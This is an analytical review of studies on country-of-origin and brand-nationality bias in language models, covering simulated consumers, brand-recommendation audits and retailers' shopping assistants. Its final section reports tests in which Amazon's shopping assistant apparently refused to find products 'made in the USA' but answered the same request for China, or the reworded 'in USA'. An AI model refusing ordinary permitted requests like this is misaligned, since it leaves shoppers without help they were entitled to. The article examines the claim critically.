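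Even if most of it remained, it would be about the people receiving the presents. The models used a country to guess what sort of present would suit someone who lives there, and had no information about where either present came from. An assistant that associates Malawi with cheap gifts may or may not also rate goods made in Malawi as poor.

### The buyer's country and the product's country

Kamruzzaman and colleagues based their claim of a country-of-origin effect on their last experiment. The user said which country they were from and what they wanted to buy, and asked whether to choose a global or a local brand that cost the same. GPT-4o recommended the local brand 75% of the time, Mistral 76% and Llama 85%, while Gemma recommended the global brand 77% of the time. For electronics, GPT-4o favoured global brands too.

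In this experiment the country belongs to the buyer. Neither product has an origin label, and the model doesn't know where either was made. To see why this matters, add the user's country, $u$, to the average rating $R(x, c)$ of listing $x$ with label $c$. The origin penalty becomes

$$P_u = R(x, \text{Germany}, u) - R(x, \text{China}, u).$$

Measuring it requires changing $c$ and keeping $u$ the same. Kamruzzaman and colleagues changed $u$, and their question had no $c$ at all.

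A model could produce the same penalty for a German user either because it rates German kettles higher for everybody or because it favours products from the user's own country. Only a test that varies both the label and the user's country can distinguish these two biases, as the following invented ratings show.

| Kind of bias | User | German label | Chinese label | Penalty $P_u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
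| German goods have a better reputation | German | 8.1 | 7.4 | 0.7 |
| German goods have a better reputation | Chinese | 8.1 | 7.4 | 0.7 |
| The user's own country comes first | German | 8.1 | 7.4 | 0.7 |
| The user's own country comes first | Chinese | 7.4 | 8.1 | −0.7 |

A model's choice between a global and a local brand doesn't show which of these it has. A model that rated Chinese goods lower for everyone could still recommend the local brand to a user in China, because the global brand's nationality isn't stated and it might be Chinese too.

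The buyer's country may not have influenced the answers in Kamruzzaman and colleagues' experiment. They used the 193 member states of the United Nations and four product types, which makes 772 combinations, exactly the number of questions. That leaves no questions in which the user didn't mention a country, so nobody can tell whether the models would have recommended local brands anyway. GPT-4o recommended global brands in exactly 25% of cases, the same share it would get by always choosing the global brand for electronics and the local one for shoes, clothing and drinks. If it did, the user's country made no difference to its answers.

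The researchers suggest that naming the domestic country can reverse the bias towards global brands that they found with the fill-in sentences. But the task also changed. Describing a brand's shoes as "unfashionable" is different from advising someone who can have either brand at the same price. A model might associate "local" with lower quality and still recommend buying local.

Position bias may explain Gemma's opposite result. Many models tend to choose an option because of where it stands in the list, and the question mentions the global brand before the local one. The 772 questions are too few to cover every combination in both orders. The researchers told the models to ignore the order, but a model may not be able to do so. Buecheler and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, a model of about Gemma's size, depended so heavily on position that they left it out of their comparisons between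 models. Position bias can also favour later options, so it could have raised the other three models' figures for local brands.

All the questions were in English, but many of these users would presumably have written in another language. This could matter, because Chu and Hou found that Claude abandoned a famous brand much less readily in English than it did on average across English and Chinese.

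A preference for local brands also wouldn't necessarily favour locally made goods. Coca-Cola is a global brand, but bottlers produce it in many of the countries where people drink it. A Nigerian shoe brand may import its shoes from China. A Nigerian user who followed GPT-4o's usual advice and chose the local brand each time could buy the imported shoes and turn down the drink made in Nigeria.

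## Models used as stand-ins for human consumers

Simulated consumers appeal to companies because they are much cheaper than surveys. To compare costs, Wang, Zhang and Zhang assume in *Large Language Models for Market Research* that a human respondent costs $50 and a model's answer is free. At those prices, a company can test twenty labels almost as cheaply as two, and repeat the test whenever tastes change. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2025) list more than ten firms that sell customer research based on language models, including the polling company Ipsos.

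A simulated consumer should reproduce people's origin penalty, fair or not, because exaggerating it can lead a company to lose money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people a year see a kettle's listing, each sale earns €10, and a Chinese label lowers the chance of a sale by 3 percentage points. The company then loses 3,000 sales, or €30,000, a year, so it shouldn't pay an extra €60,000 a year to assemble the kettle in Germany. If the model predicts a 10-point fall, the loss looks like €100,000 and the move looks profitable. Moving would leave the company €30,000 a year worse off, even though the model correctly predicted that the label reduces sales.

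### A 13-point penalty for Chinese vaccines

To check a model for this kind of exaggeration, researchers need human answers to the same questions. A good source is a conjoint experiment, in which buyers choose between products whose attributes vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each attribute matters. Kreps, Prasad and colleagues (2020) ran one in July 2020 for *Factors Associated With US Adults’ Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination*, before any COVID-19 vaccine was available in the United States. They showed 1,971 US adults five pairs of hypothetical vaccines and asked them to choose one vaccine or neither from each pair.

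Seven attributes varied at random: efficacy, length of protection, the risk of severe side effects, the risk of mild ones, the type of government authorisation, who recommended the vaccine, and its origin (the United States, the United Kingdom or China). Because they varied independently, the average difference between Chinese and American vaccines reflects their origin and not, say, lower efficacy among the Chinese ones.

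| Change in the vaccine | Effect on the chance that people chose it |
|---|---|
| Chinese origin instead of American | −13 points |
| British origin instead of American | −4 points |
| 90% efficacy instead of 50% | +16 points |
| Recommended by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention instead of President Trump | +9 points |
| Severe side effects in 1 in 1,000,000 people instead of 1 in 10,000 | +7 points |
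| Protection for five years instead of one | +5 points |

The 95% confidence interval for the penalty for Chinese origin runs from 11 to 15 points. People chose each vaccine they saw about 39% of the time on average, so the penalty implies that they chose American vaccines roughly 45% of the time and Chinese ones 32%. The penalty was nearly twice as large as the benefit of making severe side effects a hundred times rarer. When people judged each vaccine separately, 60% were at least slightly likely to take an American one and 50% a Chinese one.

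The descriptions already gave the efficacy and risks, so people weren't using the country just to guess them. But they may have doubted the numbers or objected to China for other reasons. Daziano (2022), in *A choice experiment assessment of stated early response to COVID-19 vaccines*, also found that Americans viewed Chinese origin very negatively, this time in a survey that included the vaccine's cost.

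The 13-point effect is not a good estimate for a product such as a kettle, because a vaccine is injected and this one was for a pandemic that began in China. Kreps and colleagues also describe the origin as the country that developed the vaccine, which is closer to a place of design than to a "made in" label. Like most of the studies in the human meta-analyses, the experiment recorded what people said they would do.

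### The same choices put to GPT models

Wang, Zhang and Zhang gave a sample of these choices to two versions of GPT-3.5, to GPT-4 and to GPT-4o, OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024. The basic prompt told the model to "act like a random person" deciding whether to be vaccinated, listed the vaccines' attributes, including a line such as "Origin: China", and asked for a one-letter answer. The comparison leaves out people who declined the vaccines, because many public chatbots wouldn't choose that option.

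To compare the models with people, the researchers estimated a weight for each attribute level. A vaccine's score $s$ is the sum of its weights, and the chance of choosing vaccine A is

$$\Pr(A) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{1 + e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}},$$

where the 1 stands for taking neither. The more negative the weight on "China", the larger the origin penalty. There are eleven weights in all. The researchers took the percentage gap between each estimated weight and the weight from the full human survey, then averaged the eleven gaps.

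The table shows how this average error changed when 1,000 model answers replaced the 100 human choices or were pooled with them. Positive numbers mean the model made the estimates worse.

| Model and prompt | Model answers only | Human and model answers pooled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (newer version), basic | −2.2 points | −3.2 points |
| GPT-4, basic | +21.6 | +16.2 |
| GPT-4o, basic | +22.5 | +17.3 |
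| GPT-4o, step by step | +27.4 | +20.5 |
| GPT-4o, after extra training on 50 human choices | +11.6 | +8.0 |

One hundred choices from 20 people gave a better picture of American preferences than 1,000 answers from GPT-4o. The more capable models did worse than GPT-3.5, and asking them to reason step by step increased the error. Wang, Zhang and Zhang suggest that the better models become "overly rational", which is a plausible conjecture. Results also varied by product. In a second test, on sports cars, GPT-4o's answers with the basic prompt raised the error by 454 points, while GPT-4's raised it by only 20.

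These results don't show whether the models penalized Chinese vaccines more than people did, less, or about the same. The tables, including those in the appendix, report only the total error. A model that doubled the human weight on China and matched people on everything else would have an average error of about 9%, but so would one that instead doubled the weight on one of the endorsements. One chart plots each weight separately, but it pools human and model answers, so it doesn't isolate the models' own weight on origin.

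The step-by-step prompt is a poor test of origin in any case. As printed, it tells the model to compare the two vaccines on efficacy, length of protection, severe side effects, mild side effects, authorisation and endorsement, but not origin, and then to choose based on that reasoning. A model that follows these instructions chooses after writing six comparisons that don't mention China, so the prompt could easily reduce a penalty that the basic prompt would reveal. In the printed example, the model also wrongly treats a 1-in-10 risk of mild side effects as lower than a 1-in-30 risk. Such mistakes can distort the weights without showing how well a model imitates people's tastes.

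The respondents answered in July 2020, before anyone knew how the real vaccines would perform, whereas GPT-4o was trained on text written after hundreds of millions of people had taken them. If its answers about Chinese vaccines differed from the human ones, the cause might be later news in the training data rather than a misjudgment of opinion at the time.

### Correcting a model with a small human sample

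Wang, Zhang and Zhang still see a use for model answers. Their method uses a small human sample to learn how people's answers differ from the model's, then adjusts a much larger set of model answers.

Suppose a company asks people 200 questions in which they choose between a German-made and a Chinese-made kettle at varying prices, and asks a model the same questions.

| Model's choice | Number of questions | People chose the Chinese kettle |
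|---|---|---|
| Chinese kettle | 40 | 32 times (80%) |
| German kettle | 160 | 48 times (30%) |

People chose the Chinese kettle in 80 of the 200 questions, or 40%, and the model in only 20%, so the model exaggerates the penalty. The company then asks the model 1,000 new questions, and it chooses the Chinese kettle in 250 of them. Instead of taking those answers literally, the company counts each "Chinese" answer as an 80% chance that a person would choose the Chinese kettle, and each "German" answer as a 30% chance:

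$$0.25 \times 0.80 + 0.75 \times 0.30 = 0.425.$$

The corrected estimate is 42.5%, compared with 25% from the model alone. Pooling all 1,200 answers would give 27.5%, because the model's answers greatly outnumber the human ones.

The real method also takes the products' attributes into account when it predicts the human answer. It could therefore learn that a model overreacts to a Chinese label but responds normally to price. Write $g_j(x, z)$ for the predicted chance that a person picks option $j$, given the attributes $x$ and the model's answer $z$. The researchers then choose the weights $\beta$ that maximise

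$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_j g_j(x_i, z_i) \log \sigma_j(x_i; \beta),$$

where $n$ is the number of model answers and $\sigma_j$ is the choice probability from the formula above. This is the standard way to fit such weights, except that predicted human choices replace observed ones.

With 100 human vaccine choices, the correction reduced the average error by 6.5 to 9.6 points, depending on the model and prompt. Reaching the same accuracy without a model would have taken roughly twice as many human choices. The benefit shrank as the human sample grew. With 200 choices, the best set-up reduced the human data needed by about 25%, and two of the GPT-3.5 set-ups didn't reduce it at all.

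This can work even if the model doesn't resemble people. Wang, Zhang and Zhang point out that it could even give the opposite of the human answer every time, because a consistent error is easy to undo. A company with some human answers for comparison could therefore correct for an exaggerated origin penalty, but those answers have to cover the label in question. A correction learned from Chinese and German kettles is little help in predicting how people would react to a Vietnamese one.

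In *Agentic Economic Modeling*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to a much larger conjoint study of delivery options, with more than four million observations. Four of the seven authors work at Amazon. Uncorrected answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, were no better than the small human sample, but a correction trained on 10% of the human data reduced the error by 16.6 points.

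They also tried a related correction on a real experiment, in which new features on the delivery menu had cut the share of same-day orders by 0.60 percentage points. Using human results from 10% of the regions, their simulation estimated a drop of 0.65 points in the other regions. This is encouraging because the experiment measured what customers did, but national feeling probably affects the choice of delivery speed less than the choice between Chinese and German goods.

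### Details that the model fills in

The correction deals with errors after the model has answered. Gui and Toubia identify a cause of these errors in the question itself, which is that the model may silently change other attributes when a researcher changes one.

They demonstrated this with 40 grocery products and GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model from 2024. They set each product's price at one of eleven levels, from zero to twice the normal price, and asked the model to fill in a detail the prompt left out, such as what the shopper had paid last time. When the current price was higher, the model gave a higher past price, higher prices for rival products and a later expiry date for the product itself. None of these should change in an experiment, because a price that a researcher picks at random today can't affect things like what someone paid last month.

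Such associations are sensible in ordinary life, where expensive products tend to have expensive rivals and food close to its expiry date is often cheap. The prompt doesn't make clear that the price is random. In a survey of 991 Americans, fewer people wanted each product as its price rose, but the model at first became more likely to buy as the price rose, and became less likely only at higher prices. If the model treats a low price as a sign that food is about to expire, that could explain why a discount doesn't make it more likely to buy.

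The same thing could happen with an origin label. Given "Made in China" and no price, a model might answer as if the kettle cost €20, came from an unknown brand and had thin steel walls. Given "Made in Germany", it might assume a €60 kettle from a specialist shop. Let $h_G$ and $h_C$ stand for the details that the model supplies with each label. The measured penalty then splits into two parts:

$$P = \underbrace{R(x, \text{Germany}, h_G) - R(x, \text{China}, h_G)}_{\text{label alone}} + \underbrace{R(x, \text{China}, h_G) - R(x, \text{China}, h_C)}_{\text{changed details}}.$$

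If the three ratings are 8.1, 7.9 and 7.4, the label accounts for only 0.2 of the 0.7-point gap. The other 0.5 comes from comparing two different imagined kettles. Such a comparison can also hide a real penalty in a study that measures willingness to buy, because a shopper who assumes that the Chinese kettle costs €20 may be more willing to buy it.

Real shoppers draw inferences from the label, and a good simulation should reproduce them. For example, a shopper who sees "Made in China" may expect the heating element to fail early, which is a genuine country-of-origin effect. The simulation is wrong if the label also changes its assumptions about things that a real shopper could see or that the label can't affect, such as the price tag, the competing kettles or the shopper's own income.

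One remedy is to specify details such as price, brand and warranty in the prompt, so that the model has less to fill in. In the grocery study, adding a description of the shopper improved the results but didn't fully fix them. Gui and Toubia warn that extra detail also draws attention to things that shoppers often ignore. For example, a prompt that lists five rival kettles makes the model compare them, even if most people would just pick one up.

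Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model about the experiment, for example that the researcher varies the price at random and that nothing else changes. Researchers normally hide such information from human participants, who might adjust their answers to please the researcher. With models, disclosure improved the results in every case Gui and Toubia tested. It may work less well for origin labels than for prices, because a model told that a study compares Chinese and German goods might give both the same score to avoid seeming prejudiced, so it would be worth running the study with and without disclosure.

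### How well simulated shoppers match real ones

Simulations seem better at predicting the direction of an effect than its size. Gui and Toubia cite work by Hewitt and colleagues, who compared GPT-4's predictions with the results of 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. The predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.85, but the predictions were systematically too large. In 11 behavioural economics experiments from 2025, simulated participants reproduced only about half of the effects. If the pattern Hewitt and colleagues found also holds for country of origin, a simulated consumer would usually be right that a Chinese label hurts sales but would overstate how much, which would mislead a company relying on the estimate.

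More recent models have done well in a demanding comparison with real purchases. In *Seeing Like a Shopper*, Kim, Baek and Lee (2026) built simulated shoppers from Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-Flash. Each shopper represented a real household or customer and chose products from pictures of shop shelves. Two of the three authors work at a company called Intellicia.

The researchers gave the models a summary of each American household's past purchases and compared the simulated baskets with the household's later shopping trips. A product category in a simulated basket appeared in 29.1% of those trips, compared with 28.8% for a category in a basket copied from one of the household's earlier trips. The simulation was therefore realistic, but it predicted practically no better than the household's own history.

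A harder task was to predict how groups of shoppers differ when the model had only the average purchases of their age group and a description of the household. The correlation with the real differences was 0.30 in one set of households and 0.25 in another, about twice that of a statistical model trained on 383 households. These correlations are still weak, so a simulated low-income family or pensioner would often differ from the average shopper in the wrong way. A company should therefore be careful about using personas to estimate an origin penalty for each kind of customer.

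The response to price was much more realistic than in the grocery study. A 1% price increase reduced purchases by about 1.1%, between the 0.7% measured for items at Walmart and the average of 2.6% in published research. The improvement may be due to newer models, but the set-up was also different. These shoppers could see the prices of competing products, so the models didn't have to invent them. An origin test could likewise show the labelled kettle among its actual competitors.

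Kim and colleagues also found a strong position bias, including a preference for the letter A. When they painted over the products in photographs, leaving only the letters, Qwen3.8-Flash chose A 45% of the time, compared with the 9% expected from an even choice. In a test where the German kettle was always option A, this bias could account for some of the apparent origin penalty.

To simulate shoppers in Russia and Taiwan, the researchers kept the American store and gave the models only brief descriptions of the customers. The simulated shoppers partly reproduced how alcohol purchases vary by age and gender in Russia, with a correlation of 0.56. In Taiwan, customers who lived far from the store bought 1.33 times as many items per trip as those nearby, compared with 1.30 times in the simulation. Kim and colleagues attribute these results to the models' knowledge of the two markets. But the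 models may not have needed to know much about either country, because men buy more alcohol than women in many countries and people everywhere have reason to stock up when the shop is far away.

Reactions to an origin label are likely to differ more between countries than these habits do. "Made in China" is a domestic label in Shanghai and a foreign one in Berlin, and in Taipei it may carry a political meaning that it lacks in the other two cities. A company that sells in all three would need some answers from people in each city before it could trust a model's estimate of the penalty there.

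## Audits of open-ended recommendations: whose brands do models name?

A shopper who asks "What are good running shoes for a beginner?" gives the model no listings to compare, so the model has to come up with brands itself. Its answer won't tell the shopper about any brand it leaves out. Audits of open-ended recommendations ask a model many such questions and count the brands it names, and some group those brands by the country where they are headquartered.

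Unlike a label-swap test, an audit can't keep the product the same while changing the country. American shoe brands also differ from Japanese ones in price, fame and number of English reviews. An audit can therefore show that a model names American brands more often, but not that it does so because they are American. But an audit does cover how the model chooses which products to compare, a step that label-swap tests skip.

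### How ChoiceEval counts brands

*Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) presents ChoiceEval, the most detailed audit of brand nationality. The paper came out in March 2026, but its results come from March 2025, when the researchers questioned OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. All three are now far behind current models, so the results are best read as a record of how earlier models behaved.

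The researchers defined nine types of user by what they care about, such as low prices, new technology, health, convenience or the environment. GPT-4o adapted each type to each of ten topics and wrote 23 questions for every combination, 2,070 in total. Six topics are commercial (running shoes, electric cars, laptops, smartphones, hotel chains and telecommunications), and the other four include universities and weekend getaways. The researchers asked every question in English, from Sweden, in a new chat with no information about the user.

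GPT-4o then read each answer five times, and the five brands it extracted most often became the answer's "top five". A person checked the extracted lists for fifteen questions per topic and found them all correct. In *Are They Playing Favourites?*, an earlier version of the paper, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues explain that they chose five brands because people rarely consider more than three to five options. All five places count equally, so a brand that always comes first scores the same as one that always comes fifth.

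The count excluded brands that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers, which could exaggerate the lead of a country with a few big brands. If ten small European shoe brands each appeared in 3% of answers, none would be counted.

For each user type, let $n_{\text{US}}$ be the number of top-five places that went to American brands and $n_{\text{other}}$ the number that went to European (or Asian) ones. The measure is

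$$L = \ln\frac{n_{\text{US}} + 0.5}{n_{\text{other}} + 0.5},$$

averaged over the nine user types. The added 0.5 avoids dividing by zero. A value of 0 means equal numbers, and a positive value means an American lead. To turn $L$ into an ordinary ratio, raise $e$ to its power. GPT-4o's value for running shoes against Europe was 1.48, and $e^{1.48}$ is about 4.4, so it named American brands 4.4 times as often as European ones. For smartphones against Asia its value was −0.362, which makes a ratio of 0.70, or seven American recommendations for every ten Asian ones.

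### Shoes, cars, laptops and phones

The table shows the results for four kinds of product, converted in this way. The first number in each cell is the ratio of American to European recommendations, and the second is the ratio of American to Asian ones. An asterisk marks ratios that don't differ significantly from 1.

| Product | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running shoes | 4.4 / 7.2 | 4.8 / 6.8 | 3.0 / 9.1 |
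| Electric cars | 3.1 / 2.4 | 2.4 / 4.3 | 2.0 / 2.1 |
| Laptops | 143 / 2.1 | 80 / 1.1* | 56 / 1.7 |
| Smartphones | 18 / 0.70 | 12 / 0.97* | 4.1 / 0.97* |

All three models named American shoes and cars much more often than European or Asian ones. But Gemini showed no American lead over Asia for laptops. For smartphones, two models showed no American lead over Asia, and GPT-4o named Asian phones more often than American ones. The tables in Rienecker and colleagues' paper contradict the claim in its discussion that the ratios for GPT and Gemini approach or exceed 7 to 1 in every comparison.

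The very large laptop ratios mostly reflect how few laptop makers Europe has. Each user type has 115 places to fill, five for each of 23 questions. If GPT-4o gave 71 of them to American brands and none to European ones, the formula, which adds 0.5 to each count, would produce 71.5 / 0.5 = 143. When the European count is zero, the exact size of the ratio depends on the arbitrary 0.5 and is a poor measure of how the model treats European laptops.

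DeepSeek also named American brands significantly more often than European brands on all six commercial topics, and more often than Asian brands on all of them except smartphones. The gap was often smaller than in the American models, but for running shoes, DeepSeek had the largest gap of the three between American and Asian brands. For laptops, DeepSeek most often named Dell, an American brand, while Gemini most often named Lenovo, a Chinese one.

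A simple preference for home brands doesn't fit those results. Outside shopping, *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that ten Chinese models answered surveys about values more like Americans than like Chinese people. But according to *The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026), a 2026 study by Betello and colleagues found a preference for domestic brands when models from the United States, Europe and China ranked shopping items. Ranking items from a supplied list is a different task from naming brands, so this finding and the results above could both be right.

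*Cultural Encoding in Large Language Models* (Huang, Situ and Ye, 2026) compared six models and also found large differences between Chinese and Western ones. In answers to English questions, the Chinese models mentioned the brands under study 88.9% of the time and the Western models 58.3%. This is weak evidence about shopping because some of the questions named the brand, as in "What is X?", and the researchers work for a consultancy that shares its name with one of the 30 brands.

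### English questions and American users

Rienecker and colleagues interpret their results as a bias towards American companies. The models may instead have treated questions in English as coming from Americans, and their answers about weekend trips support this. All ten of Gemini's most frequent destinations were American cities, as were nine of GPT-4o's top ten, which also included Barcelona. Gemini's most frequent suggestion was Asheville, North Carolina, where few people in Stockholm would fly for a weekend. Gemini also named Verizon in 88% of its answers about telecommunications, although Verizon doesn't sell mobile plans to Swedish households.

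If the models were answering as if the user were American, a list of mostly American brands could be reasonable on that assumption but unhelpful to the Swede who asked. The remedy would then be to work out where the user lives, not to correct how the model rates foreign companies.

*The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested the effects of language and the user's location separately. In August 2026, Żatuchin asked ChatGPT for accounting software for freelancers through internet connections in four countries, with six runs for each combination of language and location. ChatGPT named an Estonian supplier every time it was asked in Estonian from Tallinn, but never when it was asked in English from the same connection, naming FreshBooks, QuickBooks and Wave instead. Two of the six English answers noted that the user was in Estonia and would benefit from software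 suited to local tax rules, but still listed only foreign products.

ChatGPT could also use the location of the connection. When asked in Turkish, it named Turkish suppliers if the connection was from Istanbul but mostly German ones if it was from Berlin. In English, it often didn't use the location, which suggests that the Swedish connection in ChoiceEval may have done little to tailor the answers to Swedes.

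English didn't simply favour American companies, however, since FreshBooks and Wave are both Canadian. For project management software, the language made no difference. ChatGPT named international products such as Asana and ClickUp in every language, even though Germany has suppliers of its own. Żatuchin suggests that language matters where national rules do, as with tax. If he is right, asking about running shoes in Swedish might not change the brands much either. The evidence comes from one question per category, and physical products have yet to be tested.

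A larger study, *The Language Blind Spot* (Żatuchin, 2026), found that the language of the question had a big effect on whether models named well-known local companies. It covers 66 brands, twelve languages and three systems that search the web, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Switching from English to a brand's home language raised the share of answers that named the brand by 80 percentage points for local brands and 15 for global ones. The questions asked about companies rather than what to buy, for example "Who are the leading companies in this industry in this market?" Żatuchin runs a company that measures brands' visibility in AI answers, so he has a commercial interest in showing that English-only audits miss a lot.

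### Different wording, different countries

No published audit appears to have repeated ChoiceEval's count by nationality with the leading models of late 2026. The closest is *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026), which put short English questions to 102 models in September and October. Parikh didn't study nationality, but he lists the brand that models named most often in each category, so it is easy to add the brands' home countries.

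| Product | "Name a brand" | "Can you recommend a brand?" | "Which one would you pick?" (after a recommendation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running shoe | Nike (US) | Brooks (US) | Brooks (US) |
| Electric car | Tesla (US) | Tesla (US) | Hyundai (South Korea) |
| Laptop | Dell (US) | Lenovo (China) | Apple (US) |
| Smartphone | Samsung (South Korea) | Samsung (South Korea) | Google Pixel (US) |

Pressing the models for a single pick changed the most common answer from an American brand to a Korean one for cars, and from a Korean brand to an American one for phones. An audit that used only one of these wordings could report a lean that another wording would reverse. ChoiceEval's top five partly avoids this problem, because a brand can be on the list even if the model wouldn't choose it as its single pick.

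In 26 of Parikh's 42 categories, the most common answer was a different brand depending on whether the prompt used "name" or "pick". In those 26, the top brand was American 21 times with "name" and 19 times with "pick", so American brands dominated either way. But the categories include banks, supermarkets and mobile carriers, where answers such as Chase, Walmart and Verizon again suit a user in the United States.

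Web search might correct such defaults, but models don't always use it. In a spot check, Parikh gave Claude Opus 5.5 access to web search, and it answered all 42 questions without searching.

### Popularity as a rival explanation

Models may name American brands because those brands are famous, in which case they would name an equally famous Japanese brand just as often. Monaco and colleagues measured the effect of fame with questions in Italian about sport, fashion and beauty, insurance and travel. They collected 19,200 answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity, and measured each brand's popularity by its number of Google searches in Italy. Brands in the most popular fifth appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. A brand with ten times as many searches as another appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred without web search, and in 0.89 more with it.

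Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, seem to disagree, since they report only limited evidence of a bias towards popular brands. They asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, for up to five brands of cordless drill, hiking jacket, coffee maker, cat food or boat cruise. Their measure of popularity, how readily consumers think of a brand, predicted the recommendations poorly. In a separate analysis, Google search interest predicted a brand's prominence better than advertising, news coverage or Wikipedia views did. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how to define popularity, because both teams found that models tend to name the brands that people search for.

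The lists also show that being American doesn't guarantee a brand a recommendation. The models never recommended drills from Craftsman or Black+Decker, or jackets from L.L.Bean or Eddie Bauer, all large American brands. Makita, from Japan, and Bosch, from Germany, appeared in every list of drills. For drills and jackets, the models recommended premium brands more than mass-market ones, so a country whose brands are mostly cheap could have few of them recommended for that reason alone.

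The models had information about the brands they omitted. When the questions described a buyer in detail, for example a teacher who needs a tough, affordable jacket for school trips, Craftsman appeared in 35% of the drill lists and L.L.Bean in 5% of the jacket lists. When the questions used phrases from the brands' own marketing, the figures rose to 81% and 89%. A model may likewise have information about a foreign brand but leave it out unless the shopper describes a need that fits it.

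Fame seems to matter less once the model is given a product to assess. In a second experiment, Monaco and colleagues gave four models five product pages to rank, and changed the names on one of them. The page ranked 0.44 places higher with its true brand and product names than with invented ones. But when they put other companies' names on it, the page ranked no higher under a famous brand than under a little-known one, within the margin of error. A lean towards American brands in open recommendations could therefore come largely from which names come up, and might not appear when the model compares listings that a shop supplies.

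None of these audits tests whether nationality still matters among equally popular brands. Researchers could test this by comparing American and foreign brands with similar search interest, price and test scores. They would have to measure search interest in the user's own country, because a brand can be well known in Japan and almost unknown in Italy.

### What would be a fair share?

ChoiceEval uses significance tests to check whether American and foreign brands appear equally often. This is a convenient baseline, but few people would call it fair for a model to recommend as many European laptops as American ones. Rienecker and colleagues therefore also compare some of their results with outside data. They note that of the ten largest running-shoe brands by sales, four are American, three are European and three are Asian.

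The source they cite actually ranks footwear companies of all kinds by revenue, and a company can sell a lot of boots or sandals without making a good running shoe. Counting companies also treats the tenth largest as equal to the first. The choice matters a great deal. If $b_{\text{US}}$ and $b_{\text{other}}$ are the shares that the two groups of brands would have in fair recommendations, the lead that remains to be explained is

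$$\frac{n_{\text{US}} / n_{\text{other}}}{b_{\text{US}} / b_{\text{other}}}.$$

GPT-4o named American shoe brands 4.4 times as often as European ones. Against a baseline of four American companies to three European ones, it favoured American brands by a factor of 3.3. If the baseline were sales instead, and American brands hypothetically outsold European ones three to one where the user shops, the factor would be only 1.5.

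Rienecker and colleagues point out that the Chinese company BYD sells more electric cars than any other company in the world. But in March 2025 BYD sold passenger cars in Sweden and not in the United States, so leaving it out of a recommendation would have been right for an American shopper but an omission for a Swedish one.

Sales are a questionable standard because a recommendation should identify what suits the shopper, not what most people buy. Models also don't simply recommend firms in order of size. In *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026), McKinsey ranks sixth by size among the consulting firms studied but second by how often models recommend it. That could be bias or good advice, depending on how good McKinsey is, which neither ranking measures.

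Malthouse and colleagues partly solve a related problem by listing competing brands from market data before they count the answers. Without such a list, an audit can't identify the brands that models never mention. Their list isn't wholly independent of the models, because they added brands that had appeared in trial answers. Monaco and colleagues propose going further by comparing recommendations with an independent inventory of products matched for price and specification. For a Swedish beginner with €100 to spend, that would mean listing the suitable shoes on sale in Sweden, with independent test results, and checking whether American brands still appear more often than equally good brands from other countries.

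Even that comparison would measure brand origin, not the effect of a "made in" label. ChoiceEval classifies brands by headquarters, so a Nike shoe counts as American even if it was made in Vietnam. A model that marked down every listing labelled "Made in Vietnam" could still recommend Nike in most of its answers.

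## Tests of retailers' own assistants

In *Made in America, Hidden by AI*, Meyer and Harris (2026) of Columbia Law School asked the assistants that Amazon and Walmart run in their own shops about where products were made. They found that Amazon's Alexa for Shopping refused to look for products "made in the USA" but answered equivalent questions about products made in China. ChoiceEval and the other audits questioned general-purpose models, and the counts of brands by nationality used the location of company headquarters.

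The test was whether the assistant would find goods from a country the shopper named. A refusal is therefore a failure to do what the user asked, however the model rates American products. The test did not involve label swaps, because nobody changed a listing.

Meyer and Harris work at Columbia's Center for Law and the Economy, which Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), formed in 2026 with the law professor Lev Menand. The FTC sued Amazon under Khan, and Meyer was its chief technologist for part of that time, according to PPC Land. The conversations with the chatbots are still real, but these ties are a reason to consider them separately from the report's conclusions about Amazon's motives.

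Amazon launched Alexa for Shopping on 13 May 2026 and the report came out on 30 July, so the Amazon tests must have been run in the eleven weeks in between. Walmart's assistant, Sparky, had been available since June 2025.

### Four questions about fishing reels

The best-known example is a request for fly-fishing reels. Baratta, a writer for *The American Prospect*, describes three wordings that Meyer and Harris tried. *Study Says Amazon, Walmart Suppress American Made* (Steiner, 2026) quotes a press release that adds the question about China.

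| What the shopper asks for | What Alexa does |
|---|---|
| Reels made in the USA | Replies that it doesn't have access to that information |
| Reels, with no country | Shows a large selection, but not the American-made reels the shopper wanted |
| Reels "in USA" | Shows American-made reels |
| Reels made in China | Gives a detailed list with purchase recommendations |

Alexa also refused to look for American-made boots, PPC Land reports.

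Amazon's assistant refused a question but answered it when only the country was changed from the USA to China, or when only the word "made" was dropped. Meyer and Harris conclude that Amazon had the data. Adams (2026), in *Walmart and Amazon’s AI Chatbots Can Spot ‘Made in USA’ Fraud*, quotes their description of the refusal as "an engineered block, not a genuine data gap".

The rewording shows that Alexa could produce a list of supposedly American reels, but it is weaker evidence that Amazon had reliable data on where they were made. "In USA" could also mean reels on sale in the United States or reels from American brands. The model may have picked a brand known for its American factory, or matched the words "Made in USA" in product titles, some of which are false. Nobody can tell how reliable Alexa's information was without checking where each reel on the list was made.

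The result could also be due to chance, since chatbots' answers vary. Neither the abstract nor the news coverage gives the number of times Meyer and Harris tried each wording. If Alexa refused half of all such questions at random, it would refuse the "made in the USA" question and answer both the "in USA" and "made in China" ones one time in eight.

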